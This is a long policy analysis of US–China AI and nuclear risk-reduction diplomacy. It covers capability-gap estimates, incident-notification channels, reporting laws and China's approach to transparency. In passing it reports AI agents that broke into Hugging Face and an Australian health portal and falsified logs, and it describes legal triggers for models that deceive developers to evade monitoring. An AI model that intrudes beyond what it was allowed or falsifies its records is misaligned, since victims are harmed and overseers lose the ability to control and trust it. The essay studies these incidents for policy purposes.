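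Parity best explains the 1972 arms limits, the commission that carried them out, and the Basic Principles, in which Moscow wanted written recognition of its new standing. Fear explains the hotline. The Incidents at Sea Agreement addressed a milder problem, a nuisance that was damaging both navies' ships. The 1971 agreement is harder to explain because no scare preceded it, but parity helped indirectly, since the officials who wrote it were meeting to negotiate arms limits.

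An AI cap may well have to wait for something like parity, while an incident channel needs only two governments that could each be harmed by a misread intrusion. A lead in AI models does not protect American hospitals and power grids from a cyberattack launched by mistake.

### The climate in late 2026

Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) call the present US–China relationship a "fragile" détente. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Xi hugged Trump at the airport in Shenzhen on 18 November and that the two sides promised an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Days earlier, Washington had tightened its controls on AI chips, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures.

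Nixon's détente coexisted with worse conflict, including the US bombing of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, around the time of the 1972 summit, but there were more reasons to pursue it. Of its five motives, only trade clearly has a strong counterpart today, since China wants chips and the United States wants rare earths. Washington has no war on the scale of Vietnam that it needs Beijing's help to end, and Taiwan, the closest parallel to Berlin, is no closer to a settlement. AI development costs more than most weapons programs, but private investors pay for most of it in the United States, so the budget gives Washington little reason to slow down.

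The present warmth also depends heavily on two men. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", and Trump has about two years left in office.

### How far China is behind

The most careful public estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models comes from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine sets of problems in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It found the model about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model matched American models that were only two months old.

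Much of the difference comes from the tests. DeepSeek scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one set of competition mathematics, but they scored about 32% and 71% on difficult hacking challenges. Even a large difference in ability produces a small difference in score near the top of an easy test. CAISI's combined scale put GPT-5.5 ahead by 460 points, and every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek had an even chance.

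Both evaluators have an interest in the result. DeepSeek wants customers, and CAISI belongs to the department that administers chip export controls, which look more successful if the gap is wide. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the scores, and two of the tests used problems that developers could not have trained on.

Other estimates fall on both sides of CAISI's:

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
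|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress | Seven months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | Chinese models against the US frontier, with data to December 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Four to seven months | Open models against the frontier |
| Stanford University's AI Index, 2026 | 2.7% | Scores of the top US and Chinese models |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year | Scores on one public ranking, LiveBench |
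| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | 47 points against 65 | Scores on an index that had recently changed its method |

The second, third and fourth figures are as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) and The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The last comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That article forecasts that the lag will grow to as much as nine months because Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and because American laboratories are getting better at preventing distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

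Even a lag expressed in months depends on how it is measured. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that labs release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Suppose American models score 100 in January, 110 in May and 120 in September, and a Chinese model scores 113 in December. The lag is seven months measured from the next weaker American model, three months from the next stronger one, and about six months from early June, when a line drawn through the American scores reaches 113.

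A lag of four to nine months is a reasonable estimate, and the 2.7% and 3% figures probably understate it. The Chinese models are clearly behind in hacking, the skill that matters most for an incident channel, but the size of the gap is uncertain. CAISI estimated the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, from a single set of 41 tasks. These comparisons also cover only released models, and neither country knows exactly what the other's laboratories are withholding.

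### What the gap does to bargaining

Finke notes that the incentives to sign an agreement limiting AI may be sensitive to the size of the US lead over China. They also depend on the form of the limit. If both countries agree to a fixed ceiling on capability, the United States reaches it first and China catches up about seven months later. If both instead pause for six months, China is still about seven months behind when they resume. The leading country should therefore prefer a pause to a ceiling, and the trailing country the reverse.

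The best argument that a leader has no reason to bind itself is that the usual proposal, a ceiling on the computation used in training, is particularly bad for the leader. Finke points out that models would continue to improve under such a ceiling through better data and methods. The United States would give up its biggest advantage, chips. Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's Rubin processor at 50 petaflops when running models, against 2 for Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.)

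The history of multiple warheads shows the risk of relying on a technological lead. By 1969 the United States had tested missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and the Soviet Union had not. Nixon's options included a ban on them. According to Wu, Kissinger suggested that Nixon begin with an ambitious offer but attached a demand for on-site inspection to ensure that Moscow would refuse, which it did. Within about five years the Soviet Union was deploying multiple warheads on much bigger missiles, and by the late 1970s American planners feared that these could destroy their land-based missiles in a first strike. Washington then spent years trying to negotiate them away, but the treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles never took effect.

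Moscow might have refused a ban even without the inspections, since it was about to start its own tests. But the American lead lasted about five years, and the problem it left behind lasted for decades. A seven-month lead in AI would be a much weaker reason to refuse.

Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives the president "more leeway" to approve talks, according to The Straits Times, though Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Kennedy's hotline fits this view, as does Wu's observation that presidents with a reputation for toughness, such as Nixon and Reagan, found agreements with Moscow easier to defend at home. But Chan is describing willingness to talk, and a president who feels secure enough to talk may also see no need to make commitments.

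Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, is more pessimistic about the same gap. According to VOA, he told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation, and that the September summit may already have produced about as much as the relationship can support. If the gap closed, Chan's reasoning implies that Trump would become warier, while the argument from parity implies that both sides would eventually become more willing to accept limits. Nobody can test either prediction yet, because estimates disagree even about whether the gap shrank or grew in 2026.

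To Beijing, safety talks can look like a way to slow the country that is behind. Wu writes that one purpose of arms control is to limit the opponent's power, preserve one's own and steer the competition toward areas where one has the advantage. A Chinese official who thinks this way will notice that Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue for Washington, runs a department that helped draft the latest chip controls. The agenda can raise the same suspicion. Some Americans want a red line against stealing models, which sounds like a safety measure in Washington but could also cover distillation, one of the ways Chinese laboratories are thought to keep up.

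An incident channel is easier to defend against this charge because reporting accidents does not change the gap between the two countries. If anything, the duty to report would fall more heavily on the leader at first, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health portal were American, and the most capable agents will probably cause the most serious accidents. But Beijing would be right to be suspicious if Washington used the channel to press China to stop releasing open models on the ground that anyone can misuse them.

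### Whether the 2026 incidents can serve as the scare

The timing suggests that the incidents of 2026 helped a little. They cannot have started the AI dialogue, because China announced formal talks in May and the Hugging Face attack came in July. But the channel for incidents appeared only in the September texts, about ten weeks after the attack. The attack may have led the two sides to add this specific promise to a general dialogue.

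The attack by a few hundred AI agents on an American company was a mild scare. Nobody died, no Chinese network seems to have been involved, and Trump and Xi never had to wonder whether the other was attacking. Finke cites a report that Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban crisis at one in three or higher, and argues that a belief that strong led governments to accept inspections they would otherwise have thought too costly or intrusive. No leader has said anything comparable about the AI attack.

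The 1967 collisions more closely resemble the incidents so far, since they too caused alarm but little harm. Washington proposed talks within a year, but Moscow did not respond until 1970, after sailors had died. If that pattern holds, the incidents so far are enough to produce a promise, but detailed terms will come only after a worse one.

A worse accident might not help, however. The missile crisis pushed Kennedy and Khrushchev together partly because each had seen that he could lose control of events. When a scare is plainly one side's fault, the other may be too angry to negotiate and the culprit too embarrassed, as Beijing was when it refused the Pentagon's call about its balloon in 2023. Talks can still follow, as they did in 1985, when American and Soviet commanders met within weeks of Nicholson's death. But if an American AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital, the AI dialogue could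 as easily collapse as produce an agreement. The best time to write the rules is probably now, while the known accidents have embarrassed only American companies and neither government has a victim to avenge.

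## Private AI developers and state-owned arsenals

In Article 1 of the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, each government promised to guard against accidents with nuclear weapons "under its control", and both knew which weapons those were. Bessent wants each country to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes. But the US government does not own the models behind the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian health portal. OpenAI built and ran those models, and it kept the records.

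Private companies also did much of the work on the American nuclear arsenal. Boeing built Minuteman missiles, and AT&T managed one of the weapons laboratories for more than forty years. But the government owned the warheads, and only military officers could launch them. When fuel leaked from a Titan II missile in an Arkansas silo in September 1980, Air Force commanders in Omaha followed events by telephone for hours before the missile exploded. The government therefore already had the information it needed to give any warning it owed Moscow.

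### Kissinger and Allison's three contrasts

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) listed private ownership first among three differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas companies are far ahead of any government program in AI. Kissinger and Allison expected these companies to give national interests too little weight because they are competing with one another. They also argued that nuclear weapons are physical objects a rival can count, while AI is digital and hard to observe in use, and that AI advances too quickly for negotiations that take years.

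The difficulty of counting AI systems is a serious problem for a cap, but a duty to report accidents doesn't require a count. The contrast with nuclear arsenals is also less sharp than it sounds, because the largest training runs need thousands of chips in data centers that satellites can see, though a finished model can fit on a portable disk drive.

A better objection is that AI changes too quickly for agreements to keep up. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the pace at which militaries can absorb AI matters more than the pace of the technology, and that absorption is slow enough for an agreement reached now to stay relevant for years. This is persuasive for AI in command systems, but less so for OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

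Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, doubt that the time is right for arms control but see a use for confidence-building measures. Hatz found that the role of non-state developers is a standard criticism of the nuclear analogy. She replies that a nuclear policy that would fail for AI can still show what a new design has to change. An incident channel for AI would have to change how the government learns about incidents.

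### From a company's logs to Beijing

Suppose an American company's AI agent gets into the network of a Chinese health ministry. Before Beijing receives a notice, four things have to happen:

1. The company notices what its agent has done.
2. The company decides to tell the US government.
3. The agency that receives the report passes it to the office that runs the channel.
4. That office decides that the event falls under the agreement and sends a message.

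The 1971 agreement regulated only notification between the US and Soviet governments, because military discipline ensured that incidents were reported internally. Paul Triolo told VOA that the US and China would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

The Australian case gives some idea of how long the second step can take. OpenAI learned of the breach in August 2026 and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. The company may have needed some of that time to find out what the agent had reached. If the portal had been Chinese and OpenAI had told Washington on the same schedule, the 24-hour period in the draft rules would have started on 10 September, and Washington could have complied by sending its first notice on the 11th.

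Companies have less reason than governments to report a break-in quickly. In the earlier example, a government lost 10 by sending a short notice and 100 if the break-in was misread, so it was better off reporting whenever the chance of a misreading was above 10%. A company bears all the embarrassment of a report but only a small part of the damage from a diplomatic crisis. If its share of the 100 is 5, it loses less by staying silent, even when it is certain Beijing will misread the event.

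A fine can correct this, but it has to be large. If an incident has a 10% chance of being misread and the authorities discover half of all unreported incidents, staying silent costs the company an average of 0.5 plus half the fine. The company will report only if the fine is above 19, nearly twice the cost of reporting.

### What companies must report now

In the United States, the clearest duties on private AI developers are in state laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table compares these laws with the closest national rules in the United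 States and China.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Frontier AI developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier AI developers | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| US federal law of 2022 on critical infrastructure | Organizations that suffer a cyber incident | A substantial incident in their own systems | 72 hours, once the implementing rules are in force |
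| China, cybersecurity measures of November 2025 | Network operators | An incident above a set level of severity in their networks | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |

The two national rules mainly require victims to report. A Chinese power company must quickly report a break-in to its systems, but a Chinese laboratory whose agent breaks into an American power company may have had no incident in its own network. Neither US federal law nor Chinese law appears to include a general requirement that developers report a model that has escaped control. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking some companies to let the government review powerful models 30 days before release, according to the editors' introduction to an essay by the historian Niall Ferguson in The Free Press. Compliance is voluntary, and the order concerns releases, while the agents that attacked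 Hugging Face were still in testing.

California's deadline is less of a problem than its definition. An event counts as a critical safety incident if it meets one of these conditions:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes to pass. The law defines this as a single event that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage.
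- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception are exempt.

Nobody seems to have been hurt in the Australian breach, so California probably required no report unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack is a closer case because the agents falsified logs, but lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test is "designed to elicit" such deception. California would not require a report if an agent openly copied files from a Chinese missile brigade, although few incidents would be more likely to cause a crisis. A channel to Beijing has to carry events that the other government might take for an attack, even if they cause none of the harm that California's rules cover.

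A report that reaches California might not reach the federal government. Under the codified text on the legal website Counsel Stack, state officials "may" pass reports on, but they must first give strong consideration to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. If OpenAI had used the full 15 days after it identified its agents on 20 July, California would have received the report on 4 August. If California had told the federal government that same day, a notice to China would have been due on 5 August, 25 days after the attack began. Even if California had not passed the report on, China could argue that the United States had known since 4 August, because international law generally treats a state government's officials as part of the national state.

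The fines are small too. New York's amendment cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's cap is $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which both laws begin to treat a developer as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. The damage to a company's reputation if someone exposes its silence is probably the stronger incentive.

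A federal rule could borrow two features of the California law. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the state's emergency office, Cal OES, collects them through a confidential portal that is also open to the public, so an employee or a victim can report an incident that a company has not. California may also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own, so Congress could create one national duty without making companies report twice.

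Such a rule would need to use the same list of incidents as the agreement with China and give companies 24 hours from discovery to report. In the July case, Washington would have known by 21 July and Beijing by 22 July, two weeks sooner than under California's timetable. But the Trump administration wants a federal law mainly to replace differing state rules. If Congress overrode the state laws without adding a reporting duty, American developers would no longer have any clear legal duty to take the second step.

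### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could shut down its July agents because it was running them. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that power, because anyone who downloads them can run copies on their own machines, retrain them and remove the safeguards without the developer seeing it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is decentralized and often openly available.

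If a gang in a third country retrained a Chinese open model and used it to attack an American water company, Bessent's wording might require Beijing to give notice, since the incident could count as involving one of China's models. But neither Beijing nor the Chinese company would know about the attack. The duty in the 1971 agreement to make a stray weapon harmless would also be impossible to meet, because nobody could find all the copies of the model.

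Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's signing memorandum, under which a developer's report may describe the limits of what it knows when an unaffiliated third party has modified its model. California's law reaches even fewer open models, since it encourages but does not require reports on models below its training-compute threshold. DeepSeek-R1 used about a twenty-fifth of that amount.

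An agreement should therefore assign the duty to report based on who is running the system. For a closed model that is usually the developer, and for an open one it is a customer, a cloud company or a criminal. Cloud companies are the most useful of these because they know whose machines sent the traffic and can switch them off. The developer's country could still have a lighter duty to answer technical questions, such as how to recognize the model's output or which safeguards people have already learned to remove.

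The agreement should also make clear that a model's origin is weak evidence of who is behind an attack, since American investigators might easily treat the use of a Chinese model as proof of Beijing's involvement. Bessent, as AsiaOne reported, complained about "dangerous" Chinese models without saying who was using them. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing is behind an intrusion and then finds that the attacker used a Chinese model. If Beijing's hackers would use one 90% of the time and other attackers 60% of the time, because such models are free and good, the chance rises only to 27%.

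### Who answers for a private agent

Washington would plainly have been responsible if a stray American missile had landed in Siberia, but it might not be responsible if a private company's AI agent damaged a Chinese hospital. Under the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a country is normally responsible for what its private citizens and companies do only if it directed or controlled the conduct, or later adopted it as its own. If OpenAI's agents were acting against the company's wishes, Washington could truthfully say that it had done none of these things.

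A country can be at fault for failing to stop private harm. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, killing 44 men. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. The court described a state's duty not to "knowingly" let its territory be used for acts against the rights of other states. Some years earlier an arbitration tribunal had held Canada responsible for damage to farms across the American border from the fumes of a privately owned smelter.

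These cases suggest that Washington would have to act once it knew that an American AI agent was loose in a Chinese network. They also give governments a reason not to ask their companies for reports, because a government that never asks can say it did not know. Courts do not always accept this excuse, as Albania found when it denied knowing about a minefield off its own coast, but a government's ignorance of what is happening inside a company's servers is much more believable. An AI agreement could remove the excuse by treating each government as knowing, once the reporting deadline passes, whatever its companies are legally required to tell it.

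The United States and the Soviet Union once settled a similar dispute over private companies in space. In 1962, the year AT&T's Telstar satellite went into orbit, the Soviet Union proposed that only states be allowed to operate there. The United States wanted to leave room for companies. Their compromise became Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which allows companies to operate in space but makes each government internationally responsible for its own companies and requires it to provide "authorization and continuing supervision". The Soviet Union could therefore take complaints about American companies to the US government.

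The same bargain for AI would make Washington answerable for agents that American companies run, and Beijing for agents that Chinese companies run. It would probably have to exclude open models that other people run, since Beijing would not accept liability for every copy. The authorization requirement is a larger difficulty. A company needs a license to launch a rocket but not to test a thousand agents, and an administration that has asked for voluntary reviews is unlikely to start requiring licenses to satisfy China. Supervision without licenses, through reporting and the power to order a shutdown, is a more realistic aim.

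### Agreements that have reached private companies

The 1973 US–Soviet protocol to the Incidents at Sea Agreement protects merchant ships but places no obligations on their owners, so it is a weaker answer to the ownership objection than it seems.

Under the 1987 INF Treaty, Soviet and then Russian inspectors monitored the gates of a plant in Magna, Utah, for 13 years. The plant belonged to Hercules, a private company. The government had some leverage over Hercules because it was a defense contractor, and the larger AI companies also have government contracts.

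The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to what an AI channel needs because it covers companies that have nothing to do with weapons. American chemical plants that handle certain substances above set quantities must send declarations to the Commerce Department, and the United States reports to the treaty organization in The Hague. The State Department's risk reduction center already carries messages under the convention, so the two departments that could run the American end of an AI channel have some practice. But most chemical declarations are annual, and an AI incident report would have to travel the same route in a day or two.

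The nearest model for rapid notification came out of the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, to which the United States and China both belong. It covers accidents at the facilities of a government and of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control", so it applies to privately owned reactors. A government must "forthwith" notify countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the time, place and nature of the accident.

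The trigger for notification is also useful. A country must give notice when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could affect another country's safety, regardless of the damage at home. If the trigger referred to an AI agent instead of radioactive material, it would be close to the list in the draft rules.

The convention works for private reactors because domestic law requires their operators to report to the government first. An American plant operator must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about an emergency within an hour of declaring it. Operators comply partly because the commission can revoke their licenses, a power no American agency has over AI developers.

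The convention's record is mixed, but its worst failures do not support the case against private companies. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals and suspected Mayak, a Russian state nuclear plant, but Russia denied that any accident had happened there. Chernobyl was also state-owned. A government that owns the source of an accident has to admit its own failure, whereas Washington can report a company's mistake without admitting as much fault of its own. Private ownership may therefore make an accident easier to report once the government knows about it, although it also makes the accident harder for the government to discover.

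Perry World House also argues that an agreement can refer more easily to companies' standards and tests, which are already partly public, than to classified programs that governments want to hide. California's law strengthens this argument by requiring large developers to publish the framework they use to judge catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also summarize the results and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets but must explain what kind of material they cut and why. A notice to Beijing could therefore name the published test that a model had passed or failed, without Washington revealing anything new.

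## China's view of transparency and nuclear talks

A notice that cites published tests would reveal few American secrets. Beijing will probably look more closely than Washington at what each notice reveals, because it has treated secrecy as part of its defense since it first built nuclear weapons. It has also refused or broken off most of the nuclear talks that Washington proposed. If Beijing thinks about AI the same way, the Cold War agreements are a model that only Washington has favored.

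### Why a weaker nuclear power relies on secrecy

American officials often ask why Beijing won't negotiate the measures that Moscow accepted. Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University, argues in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025) that this question assumes a rivalry between equals. Washington and Moscow each feared losing their weapons to a surprise attack, so each might have struck first if it thought the other was about to. Hotlines and launch notices eased that shared fear. China never had enough weapons to disarm the United States, so the fear was mostly on China's side.

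An example with invented numbers shows how openness could hurt the weaker side. Suppose a country has 100 missiles, and a stronger rival can find 60% of them and destroy 90% of those it finds. That leaves 46. If the rival's missile defenses can stop 20, then 26 get through, which is enough to deter almost anyone. If openness lets the rival find 95% of the missiles, only 14 or 15 survive, and the defenses can stop all of them. A country with 1,500 missiles that accepted the same openness would still get almost 200 through.

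Ambiguity about numbers also helps the weaker side. If American planners think China has between 100 and 300 missiles, they have to prepare for 300, even if it has only 100.

Chinese history reinforced this reasoning. In January 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War, Mao's government decided to build nuclear weapons. It also faced threats in two Taiwan Strait crises and from Moscow in 1969. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China into a partial ban on nuclear tests before China had tested a nuclear weapon. By the time China signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45. Wu says Chinese officials concluded from this that the superpowers write rules once they have what they need.

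That grievance has some basis, though the test ban clearly did not stop China's arsenal from growing. Wu gives estimates of about 260 warheads in 2015 and 600 in 2025. *Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu 2025), the longer article behind his essay, describes the resulting tradition of protecting military modernization, putting new capabilities ahead of reassurance and keeping a high level of secrecy.

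The case for secrecy is weaker now than it was when China had a few dozen missiles. Commercial satellite images have revealed three new fields with 320 missile silos, though not how many of the silos hold missiles. China also has missile submarines, which can hide without secrecy about its land-based missiles. Secrecy also leads American planners to prepare for the worst, because they can't tell how far the buildup will go. According to Wu, they are discussing extra warheads to aim at the new silos.

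Wu thinks China should accept that nuclear powers share an interest in avoiding war by mistake. He calls this change "nuclear learning" and expects it to come partly from unofficial talks between experts, which have trained Chinese specialists since the 1980s. The Pentagon stopped funding one such series in 2019. Wu also wants Washington to limit its missile defenses and accept that China can retaliate, since Chinese strategists won't see shared interests until they believe their forces could survive a first strike. American officials generally want Chinese openness first, and the planned "Golden Dome" missile defense system is moving them further from what Wu asks.

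### Openness about intentions

China's State Council Information Office gives the official version of the argument in its white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). According to the document, transparency should be voluntary and suited to each country's conditions. The Chinese government considers openness about "intentions and policies" more useful at present than openness about weapons, and it calls its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first the most practical transparency measure.

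This position is coherent, because a rival that believed the no-first-use pledge would know that China would not launch warheads at it unless it used nuclear weapons first, and so would not need to count them. But a government can change its intentions quickly, while hundreds of missiles take years to build, so counting weapons gives a rival some warning of a buildup that a pledge does not.

Beijing has tried to turn its no-first-use pledge into a treaty. It sent the other four recognized nuclear powers a draft on mutual no first use in January 1994 and raised the idea again in July 2024. Washington has never accepted the proposal, largely because the United States relies on the threat of first use to protect its allies. In June 1998 the two governments did promise not to target nuclear weapons at each other. Neither side can verify that promise, and crews could retarget the weapons quickly,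 but it required neither side to reveal anything.

The government says in the white paper that it is improving its "strategic early warning" and "rapid response", which could give Beijing a new reason to want accident agreements. False alarms pose little danger to a country with few warning sensors and a policy of waiting to be hit, but a country that can launch as soon as its sensors report an attack could retaliate for one that never happened, as the United States might have done in 1979. China would then have broken its no-first-use pledge by mistake. An exchange of notices about unexplained objects, like the one Moscow and Washington agreed on in 1971, would therefore be worth more to Beijing once it builds such a system.

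An American's account also gives some support to the Chinese emphasis on intentions. In War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, an organizer of a crisis simulation from the 2010s recalls that the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a disputed area to show restraint, but the Chinese team thought it had moved to a safer position from which to attack. Seeing where the carrier was did not prevent the misunderstanding. This was only one game, though, and the Chinese players might not have believed an explanation either.

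### Rules that make patrols safer

Chinese officials object to rules for ships and aircraft that meet off China's coast because they worry that safer American patrols will become more frequent. Freeman and McFarland's title, *Seatbelts for Speeders*, refers to this complaint. Secrecy has little to do with the objection, since the crews can already see each other, so the rules reveal almost nothing.

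China's logic is sound under some conditions, because agreed safety rules can encourage the patrols it wants to prevent. Suppose a patrol near the Chinese coast is worth 10 units to Washington and a collision would mean a loss of 1,000. If one patrol in 50 ends in a collision, the average loss per patrol is 20, and the patrols are not worth flying. If the rules cut the risk to one in 500, the average loss falls to 2, and Washington will fly them.

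The United States has kept flying patrols through years of near misses, so the danger doesn't seem to deter it much. If so, the danger gains Beijing little and puts Chinese pilots at risk. Beijing could answer that the United States would have flown even more patrols without the danger, and nobody can observe what would have happened.

The dispute also explains what the Chinese government means when it says in the white paper that it wants to give priority to "crisis prevention". American negotiators usually use the phrase to mean rules that keep an encounter from turning into a fight, whereas Beijing sees stopping a patrol as the obvious way to prevent a crisis over it. The Chinese government also accuses an unnamed country, plainly the United States, of hypocrisy for creating crises while calling for risk reduction.

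An AI channel could raise the same worry. If a short coded notice were enough to excuse an American AI agent that had strayed into a Chinese network, American intelligence agencies would have less reason to keep their agents out of such networks. The draft rules based on the 1971 agreement reduce this problem by also requiring the sender to stop the system and help remove any copies. Agencies would still have a reason to be careful if they expected to lose their access after every mistake.

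### The record of nuclear talks

In 2019 the Trump administration asked China to join the United States and Russia in negotiating a successor to New START, their last treaty limiting long-range weapons. China refused, saying its arsenal was far too small. At a meeting with the Russians in Vienna in June 2020, the American envoy put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs and posted a photograph. The next month Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said China would gladly join if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. The United States had more than ten times as many warheads. Wu thinks the American campaign was an attempt to shame China and strengthened the belief that arms control is a political weapon.

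The Biden administration held talks with China on nuclear risk in Washington on 6 November 2023, which Beijing called "consultations". The Americans pushed for more openness and for steps to reduce nuclear dangers, but the meeting reportedly made little progress, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. No second round followed, and in July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

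The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* notes that Chinese officials hold as policy that nuclear questions should not be separated from the rest of the relationship. On that view, it makes no sense to discuss nuclear risks calmly with a government that is arming Taiwan, though Taiwan may have been a convenient reason to end talks that Beijing did not value. Washington tends to protect such talks from other disputes, as the American and Soviet navies protected their annual review.

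New START expired in February 2026, and American officials again called for talks that would include China. That year, American and Chinese officials met quietly on the sidelines of international meetings to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

Trump said in October that he was discussing denuclearization with Russia and China. On 16 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman replied that the United States should first meet its own special responsibility to disarm, according to CRI (2026), China's state radio. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a United Nations committee the same thing that day. He called for "drastic and substantive reductions" by the country with the largest arsenal, as Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to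 address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026) relates. (Russia's total stockpile is probably at least as large as the American one, but Li's other remarks leave no doubt about whom he meant.)

Five weeks later, China agreed to talk. In Shenzhen, the three leaders declared that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026), but they gave no date, agenda or level of representation. The Arms Control Association points out that Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual condition that the larger powers cut their arsenals first. The omission may reflect a real change in policy or only a host's courtesy. The condition was still official policy in October, and China has not withdrawn it.

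Trump's account of his conversations suggests that China still asks for American cuts in private. He told Fox News on the morning of the summit that when he asks the Chinese to stop building weapons, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 of his. The American military stockpile is about 3,700 warheads, so a cut of 2,000 would leave 1,700, nearly three times China's 600. If Trump reported the offer accurately, Beijing was asking for much less than Fu Cong had in 2020. However, Beijing has not confirmed any such offer, and Trump said the cut would be hard for him to make.

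China's secrecy would be an obstacle even to a limit that required no cuts to its arsenal. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China, Russia and the United States could voluntarily keep to New START's old ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would probably stay under that ceiling even if it loaded every launcher. But Russia and the United States could be confident of this only if they knew how many Chinese silos held missiles, which Beijing keeps secret.

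### What Beijing has been willing to share

In 2009 China and Russia agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile and space rocket launches, and in 2020 they extended the agreement for ten years. Russia then had many times as many warheads as China, as did the United States, so China's smaller arsenal alone can't explain why it has no such agreement with Washington. Trust in the other government, or at least the absence of a quarrel with it, must matter too.

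In September 2024 China fired a long-range missile into the Pacific for the first time since 1980 and told the United States and several other countries beforehand. On 6 July 2026 it fired another, this time from a submarine. The State Department complained that its notice came only hours ahead and lacked important details (Frontado, 2026, *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*). New Zealand's foreign minister said his government had heard "earlier today". The launch was just after 4 p.m. New Zealand time, so his government had at most about 16 hours' notice. The 1988 US–Soviet agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice.

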